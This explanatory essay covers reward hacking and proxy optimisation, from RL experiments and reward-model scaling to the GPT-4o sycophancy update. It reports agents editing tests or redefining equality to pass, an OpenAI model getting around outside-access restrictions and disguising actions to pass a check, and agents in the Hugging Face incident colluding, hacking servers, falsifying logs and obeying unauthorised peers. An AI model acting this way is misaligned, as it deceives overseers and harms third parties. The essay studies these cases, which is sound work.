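| Covid | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | – |
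| Covid | No penalty for political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

One of the sudden falls came in a simulation of cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size kept their cars stopped on the slip road. The cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, and they greatly outnumbered the waiting ones, so average speed went up. But the average journey took much longer.

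Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition. Jumps like this are hard to foresee by following a trend, because the true scores of smaller agents give little warning. The researchers also tried to detect bad agents automatically by measuring how far an agent's choices differed from those of a trusted one. On at least one task, each detector did worse than guessing or only slightly better.

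Increasing capability in ways other than network size could also lower the true score. When the agents in the traffic task could control acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same but the true score fell. More Covid testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true score slightly without clearly changing the proxy score. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training both scores rose at first and then the true score fell.

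These results depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the agents with larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At 32 cents a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. The true reward counted only money, so it fell, even though many patients would happily pay the difference for the lower risk.

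Wrong weights did less damage than other faults. Only one of the four rewards that measured the right things but weighted them badly led to a fall as networks grew, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing, left something out or looked at only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier budget examples, in which a poor weight could be fairly harmless but an omission could be disastrous.

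A designer who checked whether the proxy and true scores were correlated could easily have missed the danger, because the correlation was positive in most of the tasks, including some where the true score fell. Only the traffic task that rewarded speed had a negative correlation.

In the traffic task, the larger networks made a new strategy possible, which may explain why the results differ from those of the language model experiments. Gao and colleagues compared two models that could both already write fluent answers. They did so at equal KL divergence, which partly cancels out any advantage one model has in moving further from its starting point.

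### Measurements on current language models

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the gold-model experiment with newer and larger systems in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

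The 2022 experiments left unclear how the peak depends on the amount of data. In later work, the highest true score that a proxy reached grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Returns therefore diminish very quickly. To raise √(log M) by 41 percent, developers have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000.

Aouad and colleagues derived this relationship from a model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that no method can raise the average true reward by more than either of two limits:

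σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

K is the KL divergence, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a particular prompt. The true score at first rises in proportion to d because of the first limit. The second limit depends only on the data, and no amount of optimisation can exceed it. If p is 1 in 100, then 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and 3 million allow at most 4.7.

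The formula fitted well even though the gold scores weren't quite normally distributed. It also fitted well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) and log M fitted too similarly to tell apart, though both fitted far better than a straight line. The formula describes the highest score each proxy reached, not how much someone would lose by optimising past that peak.

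Their model also shows that limited data need not make the true score fall. Suppose the proxy gives each response the best possible estimate of its true reward, given the comparisons. The average true score then equals the average proxy score, however the language model chooses its responses. Allowing more KL divergence can't lower either, so the true score rises and then levels off once the information in the comparisons is used up. The true score falls only if the proxy systematically overrates some responses. Real reward models can do this, because nothing forces a neural network to give cautious estimates for responses unlike any it has seen.

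In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a deliberately bad proxy reward to train Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. The average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 percent, which is no better than chance, to 7 percent.

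After training, the share of questions to which the model gave a properly formatted answer fell from 90 percent to 11 percent. When it did answer, its accuracy rose from 56 percent to 66 percent, but the second figure rests on only about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk had limited each response to 256 tokens, while the reward continued to favour length beyond that point. The model wrote long passages of legal prose and often reached the limit before the final line, where the answer belonged. It may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk note that testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to separate these explanations.

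Whether the true score fell or stayed level depends on how one counts a missing answer. Accuracy counts it as a mistake. During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a different score, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed close to zero throughout. On the test results, this score falls from about 0.10 before training to 0.03 afterwards, a much milder decline than in accuracy. Accuracy is the better guide for someone who needs an answer, but the other score reflects that a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one that someone might act on.

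Neither study settles whether a carefully made reward model still leads to a large fall in performance in current language models. Aouad and colleagues tried seriously to make a good proxy, but their law focuses on the peak. Sahoo and Shenk measured a collapse, but with a proxy that nobody would choose for a real legal assistant. Gui and colleagues' tests of real reward models remain the more reassuring evidence.

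### When optimisation leaves a weak measure alone

A faulty reward doesn't always lead to exploitation. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score, which rewards shooting enemies, as the true reward. Agents with larger networks shot less often but flew better and survived much longer. They passed more checkpoints, which also earn points, so both rewards rose. Some agents still found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without shooting.

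An optimiser may also fail to find the flaw. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) left a language model with 7 billion parameters unchanged and searched for better instructions for it. New rules for checking its own progress raised its success rate on simulated household tasks from 64 to 76 percent. The rules included opening closed containers before trying to take something out, and not repeating an action that had achieved nothing. These improvements were real, but the program that scored the tasks checked success exactly, so there was little to exploit.

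A simulated shopping task was a better test, because its reward gave partial credit for matching product features and was easier to game. The search found no new instructions worth keeping, and the score didn't change significantly. Nguyen and colleagues see this as encouraging, since the optimiser could have overfitted to the reward and didn't. But the search had at most 64 trial runs, so its failure to find an exploit gives little reason to expect that a stronger search would fail too.

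Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey this field and conclude, more pessimistically, that reward hacking and the harm it does to the true objective are inevitable. They argue that a reward reduces complicated human aims to a simple score, so that good and bad behaviour can score the same, and that strong optimisation then finds whichever behaviour is easiest. This explains the legal experiment well, since a response with an answer and one without could earn the same reward. But "inevitable" is too strong. Simplifying a goal loses information, but the model of Aouad and colleagues shows that the true score can then stay level instead of falling. The agents in Riverraid even did better on the true reward by pursuing a different one.

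### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. In a case described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

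The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that people use to rate ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted this on his blog as the explanation of what went wrong (Willison, 2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* also quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

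A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer when they read it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on such short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The episode shows that a proxy can cause trouble in a widely used product, but it is a different kind of evidence from the curves. In the gold-model experiments, researchers kept the reward fixed and optimised harder. OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards, and its tentative explanation is that a useful signal did harm partly because it diluted another one. This is closer to giving two goals the wrong relative weights.

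Before a release, OpenAI asks experts on its staff to talk to the model, because they may notice problems that automated tests miss. Futurism reports that expert testers raised concerns about this model's behaviour before the update went out, and that OpenAI disregarded those concerns. The testers' judgement probably reflected the intended goal more closely than any count of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

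## How agents behave when given a target and little else

People increasingly give a language model a target in words and leave it to work out the steps. The model then acts as an agent that can run commands, read the results and keep going for hours or days. Such an agent can go wrong even if nobody has written a faulty reward for the task. It may aim for a high test score, or for whatever it predicts someone will score highly, and ignore instructions that conflict with that aim.

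An agent that breaks an instruction may have pursued its target past any sensible limit, doing far more harm than the target was worth. The task may also have been badly set, so that breaking a rule was the easiest or only way to succeed. Or the agent may have made a plain error, such as forgetting the instruction. These causes need different remedies. A clearer task, for example, does little for an agent that forgets its instructions.

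### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat when they can't succeed honestly. It used tasks from two established programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which consists of short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which involves changes to real, multi-file software projects. Each task comes with unit tests, which run the code and check the results.

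Zhong and colleagues had a language model alter these tests in one of two ways. A *one-off* change makes a single expected answer wrong. In one problem, the correct count was 2 but the altered test required 3. A *conflicting* change keeps the correct test and adds another that contradicts it, so the same input has to give both 2 and 3. In the main experiments, the researchers told agents to follow the written specification, to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. Agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. An agent that passed had broken at least one of its instructions, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

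GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent. GPT-5 cheated much less on simpler problems, passing only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

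The methods also differed. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or had the program count how often the test called it and change its answer accordingly. The last two seem hard to do by mistake. Editing a test is more ambiguous, because a model that deletes the contradictory line and then writes correct code has disobeyed the rule about tests but may have done what the specification asked.

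Small changes to the instructions or the setting made a large difference for some models.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt in place of a loose one | Conflicting, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt in place of a loose one | Conflicting, LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict prompt in place of a loose one | Conflicting, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
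| Strict prompt in place of a loose one | Conflicting, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to end the task by reporting a fault | Conflicting, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to end the task by reporting a fault | Conflicting, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions in place of one | Conflicting, SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Under the loosest prompt, models had to write code that met the specification and passed all the tests. This was impossible, so their cheating was partly a response to contradictory instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time under a second prompt that didn't mention passing the tests, so they apparently treated passing as the target without being told to.

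The option to report a fault is the most relevant change for goals that lack a stopping point. The strict prompt already told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but by default, an agent that stopped was shown its failures and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. In the variant, an agent could end the run at once by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. This eliminated most of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3, which suggests that they had been exploiting a badly set task. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so the lack of an exit can't fully explain every model's cheating.

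Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original, honest tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their performance on those tasks recovered, though they could still cheat in ways that didn't require editing the tests.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Cheating also makes it harder to find out how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

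| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for an estimate of this size. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

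In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In both tasks, it appears to have exploited flaws in the test environment. It is harder to judge from the rate alone whether the model knew it was breaking a rule, because METR's definition also covers exploiting bugs that no instruction mentioned. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, as they did in the programming experiments.

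### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model's task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the challenge's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour getting around restrictions on outside access, then posted its result on GitHub.

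Each of the three explanations fits part of this case. The task was badly set, because it contained two conflicting instructions. The model may also have lost track of OpenAI's instruction. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them compliant for longer. But neither explanation accounts for why the model spent an hour getting around a barrier. Earlier models gave up on posting to GitHub when they found no way out, and only this lack of persistence kept them from posting. The new model faced the same confusion but persisted, and published without authorisation.

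In a second case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them. When an automatic check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to pass the check, and openly explained this in its comments to the user. It clearly hadn't overlooked the check, but given its openness, it may have mistaken a security measure for an ordinary technical fault to work around.

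OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can halt it. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, several processes had frozen, and the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out first. This looks like a mistake made while attempting a repair, and it could easily have set back the model's own work. In another, the model detected that a computing resource was missing and began exploring its user's other machines. It also tried unsuccessfully to get into machines belonging to other employees. It may have been searching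 for the missing resource or a substitute, but OpenAI saw no good reason for this behaviour.

OpenAI restored limited access. On 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident

Earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions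 allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and said they would fail if they used any other method.

Many of the tasks could not be done that way. It can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of their tasks involve flaws that aren't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had not been solved by any of the company's models before the incident.

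OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Twenty-two percent of the tasks were unsolved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

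Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked and to make their flags look legitimate. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 7 percent of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, although all the ones it found were small trials. Agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could contain clues about the scorer.

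The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so submitting the correct one would have earned full marks. Many agents continued the attack on Hugging Face days after finding it. OpenAI said the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

### What the agents were after

Early reports treated the attack as a search for answers that would let the agents pass their test. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the agents had been looking for these answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not even have considered this cheating. In its August account, OpenAI also called the attempt to look up solutions a primary driver of the attack.

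METR puts more weight on the scorer. It had AI systems analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack and label every motive those agents expressed.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
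| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the analysis listed the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR says the two were often hard to distinguish and that it had no time to check the labels carefully. Each account may therefore be right about different agents, or about the same agent at different times.

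There is clearer evidence that the agents knew they were going beyond their instructions. METR's researchers often found agents writing that the attack was outside their task, and found none that concluded it was allowed. One agent wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This contradicts Fortune's suggestion that the agents may not have seen the attack as cheating.

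Two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for many purposes. OpenAI describes some agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. Bostrom predicted instrumental goals of this kind, though the setting encouraged them in ways his argument doesn't require. OpenAI trains some of its models to work together and believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of that training.

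Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. Certain experiments on the scorer required an agent to end its run early, and the organisers recruited volunteers, sometimes under pressure. One volunteer had a very large budget left but may have given up little. It had seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify it, so it reasoned that its chance of passing might already be close to zero. Others wrote that they were helping their peers although they would gain nothing themselves.

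### Limits the agents kept

A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Others continued but observed some limits. One had access to somebody's email credentials and asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. Both were using a computer that agents had already broken into. METR concluded that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did in any important way.

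Agents almost never considered reporting anything to a person. METR searched all its records and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it, and none of those agents made a report. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others noted that they had no obvious way to make a report, but METR saw no sign that they looked for one.

Messages from other agents could overcome an agent's reluctance. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, because its task concerned a different target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the sender had no authority to give it.

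### How it ended

Nearly all the agents that METR identified as important in organising the attack stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, along with many others. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents shut them down, since none had discussed running out of budget together. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, by which time agents had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

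Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research systems. After an alert on 19 July, the company investigated and began stopping the test. The next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face, and it later quarantined the research model.

Only one of the prominent agents may have dropped the attack on its own. It had helped direct much of the work on fooling the scorer, and was attacking Hugging Face because the company's systems might control the programs in its tests. It seemed to stop after other agents found no such connection. Its record ends soon afterwards, though, so it may just have run out of budget.

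OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It will also train them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. The fault-reporting option in the programming tests gives some reason to expect that rewarding agents for stopping will help, but the option had little effect on one of the models.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

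The impossible tasks clearly played a large part in starting the incident, since nearly all the discussion on the message board came from them. A similar chain of events had begun on a much smaller scale in May, when OpenAI was training an agent and gave it a spreadsheet task that depended on links the agent couldn't open. Nobody had intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, but failed, to reach the internet by attacking the software available to it.

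Agents went on for days after they had the correct flag, so an impossible task doesn't explain their persistence. Like the machine that keeps recounting its paperclips, they had some doubt left, plenty of budget, and a target that took no account of harm to anyone else. But their doubt rested on a plain error about how OpenAI would score them. The instructions had encouraged that error by warning that agents would fail if they used any other method, although the scorer couldn't detect this. The warning was meant to prevent simple cheating, but it gave the agents a reason to attempt something much more elaborate.

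So the same agents exploited a badly set task, made an error and pursued their target past any sensible limit. To find out how much each mattered, researchers could run the test again and tell some agents that the flag alone is enough. If those agents submitted it and stopped, the mistaken belief would explain most of what followed. If they kept gathering credentials, something else must have driven them. METR could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

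When OpenAI added the system prompt and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by more than a hundredfold in some cases. The behaviour was therefore far from inevitable, but OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so it is unclear which made the difference. Training also contributed to the behaviour. During one of the runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded them for it.

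The records are also incomplete. OpenAI gave METR's researchers about 1,300 of them, which it chose largely by searching for agents that had used the message board, so we can learn little from them about the tens of thousands of other agents. If OpenAI assigned the tasks evenly, thousands of agents must have had a task that no model had ever solved, and most of them never joined the board. They may have given up, cheated in a simpler way or never found the board. The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

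The Decoder reports that in late July, shortly before METR began this investigation, it urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. By then METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major companies.

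## Whether trained systems maximise anything

Many arguments for danger, including the power-seeking theorem, are about maximisers, and critics doubt that training produces them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept going for days, but persistence alone doesn't make an agent a maximiser.

### Reward as a source of habits

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, is one of these critics. He points out that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations in the network came before it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts litter in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of noticing litter and picking it up. The robot can learn these habits without knowing about the button or wanting anyone to press it. Turner would call the robot a reward optimiser only if it reliably preferred a dirty floor with a button press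 to a clean floor without one. He didn't expect training to make reward the robot's main motive.

This doesn't make reward hacking less likely. The boat circled the lagoon because circling had earned points, whether or not anything in its network represented the score. But if Turner is right, a trained system in a new situation may just repeat what worked before instead of looking for the highest reward available.

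Turner limited his claim to methods that adjust a network directly, without giving it a model of its surroundings to plan with. In an online discussion called *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a commenter argues that even these methods can produce a system that pursues reward. For example, a network might have to choose between two levers, only the left of which gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to choose left. If its trainers then stop training it and switch the reward to the right lever, it keeps choosing left indefinitely. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can also take in a record of past rewards. After the switch, it might choose the wrong lever five times and then change to the other, even though its weights have not changed since training ended.

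The second network has learned a procedure for finding reward. Suppose the good lever gives a reward half the time and the bad one never does. Each failure then doubles the odds that someone has swapped the levers. If those odds start at 1 to 31, they rise to 32 to 31 after five failures, so a reward-maximising network should switch then.

Another commenter notes that other methods, such as best-of-n sampling, look for high scores by design. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches for moves with the highest estimated value, plus a bonus for moves it has explored less. Whether reward becomes a target therefore depends on how designers build a system and what information it receives.

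Language models are a harder case for Turner than his robot. He conceded in 2025 that they can learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were clearly thinking about how a test's scorer would score them, although such a scorer isn't the same as a training reward.

### Local peaks

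Another objection is that training may not find the weights that give the highest score. It usually raises the score by making small changes to the network's weights, one after another. It can therefore end at a *local peak*, where every small change lowers the score, even if a much higher peak exists elsewhere.

Some critics conclude that training won't produce fanatical maximisers, because extreme behaviour is rewarded only if it succeeds completely. Suppose a program that runs a warehouse scores 10 for honest work and 12 if it secretly fakes some stock counts. If it steals from suppliers, its operators notice and shut it down, so it scores 0. If it took over the world's supply chains, it would score a million. Training that searches in small steps moves the program from 10 to 12 and stops there, because every gradual route to the million passes through behaviour that scores 0.

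Even if this is right, the program still fakes its stock counts whenever nobody will notice. The argument also depends on capabilities growing slowly, so that such programs spend a long time able to do serious harm but not to get away with it.

A more basic problem is that the small steps in training are changes to a network's weights, not to its plans. Many such steps can produce a network that compares very different plans. AlphaZero's network learned through small adjustments, yet the program can give up a piece now to win many moves later. A warehouse program that could plan like this might consider the million without ever having tried the zeros.

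Whether the program would act on such a plan depends on what training had taught it to care about. The critics have a point: if operators punish serious harm for years, the program may develop a general aversion to it, because a rule against harming people is simpler than the same rule with an exception for cases where the harm succeeds completely.

### Whether consistency makes a maximiser

Another argument for expecting maximisers doesn't depend on how training works. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. Starting with tea, it pays for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again. It now has the drink it started with and three pence less. An agent can avoid this trap if its preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Coherence theorems* show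 that an agent whose preferences meet this and several similar conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Advocates of the argument expect capable agents to avoid repeated losses like this, and conclude that such agents will tend to be maximisers.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that "some utility function" could be almost anything. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect maximiser of a function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. Yet the robot has no use for money or power. A theorem that covers this robot can't establish that maximisers are dangerous. That conclusion requires the further assumption that the agent cares about something simpler, such as how many paperclips exist next year. The theorems don't imply that agents have goals of this kind,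 though people who build agents to get results may well give them such goals.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions one of the conditions, *completeness*, which requires that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent might prefer 11 paperclips to 10 but have no preference between either amount and 10 staples. (It isn't indifferent, because if it valued 10 paperclips and 10 staples equally, it would prefer 11 paperclips to the staples.) Someone could get this agent to swap 11 paperclips for 10 staples, and then the staples for 10 paperclips, leaving it worse off. The agent can avoid this loss, without becoming an expected-utility maximiser, by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

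Critics of Thornley reply that such an agent misses opportunities. Suppose it will get one of two equally likely offers: three staples for one of its paperclips, or three paperclips for one of its staples. An agent that won't trade one kind of object for the other refuses both. If it had committed beforehand to accept either offer, it would have gained one paperclip and one staple on average. An agent with this commitment acts as if it had an exchange rate, valuing a paperclip at somewhere between a third of a staple and three staples.

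This gives incomplete agents some reason to become more like maximisers, although a missed gain is a weaker reason to change than a certain loss. This reason applies only to agents that can make such commitments and care about average results. The theorems therefore can't replace evidence about how consistent trained systems are.

### Preferences that grow more consistent

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for this consistency in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear to have no preference.

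They then fitted a utility to each outcome, in the form of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that a model prefers x to y is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below z. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the chance is 76 percent.

If a model chose at random, its preferences among three outcomes would form a cycle, like the one with the drinks, a quarter of the time. In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1 percent of the time. Larger models had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility requires.

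Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things as means to an end. They used 20 short scenarios in which some situations were more likely than others to lead to a good outcome, for example with a 70 percent chance rather than 20 percent. Larger models' preferences between the situations matched these chances more closely. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic chances with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models were drawing on what they knew about cause and effect.

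The evidence that models act on these utilities is weaker. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time, whereas a strict maximiser would always do so. The models were also only stating choices, without having to act on them.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models have value systems of their own. The results count against the idea that a model's preferences are just noise. But a model could give consistent answers because it had learned a consistent set of opinions from human writing, and the researchers themselves suspect that larger models' utilities grow more alike because the models share training text. Shah's objection applies here too, since a utility function can summarise an agent's choices without being a goal that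 the agent works towards, just as someone may rank paintings consistently without ever trying to acquire one.

The content of the preferences matters as much as their consistency. More capable models were less favourable to futures in which someone had reversed their preferences. This resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom predicted, although Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models resist such changes. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power through coercion, so greater consistency didn't come with a general preference for power.

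### Errors that grow less consistent

A model with consistent preferences on a questionnaire may still behave erratically during a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail because they steadily pursue the wrong thing or because their actions don't further any goal. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. If the right answer is A, a model that always answers B has only bias. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

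For programming tasks, the researchers gave a program 1 for each unit test it passed and 0 for each it failed. Suppose a model passes a test in 30 percent of its attempts. Its average score is 0.3, so its squared bias is 0.7² = 0.49, its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and its total error is 0.70. Error-incoherence is 0.21/0.70, or 30 percent, the same as the pass rate. Across many tests, it equals the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that an earlier attempt failed. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a similar measure based on KL divergence.

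The researchers gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, software tasks and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were much more incoherent in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

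The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, which the researchers tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy.

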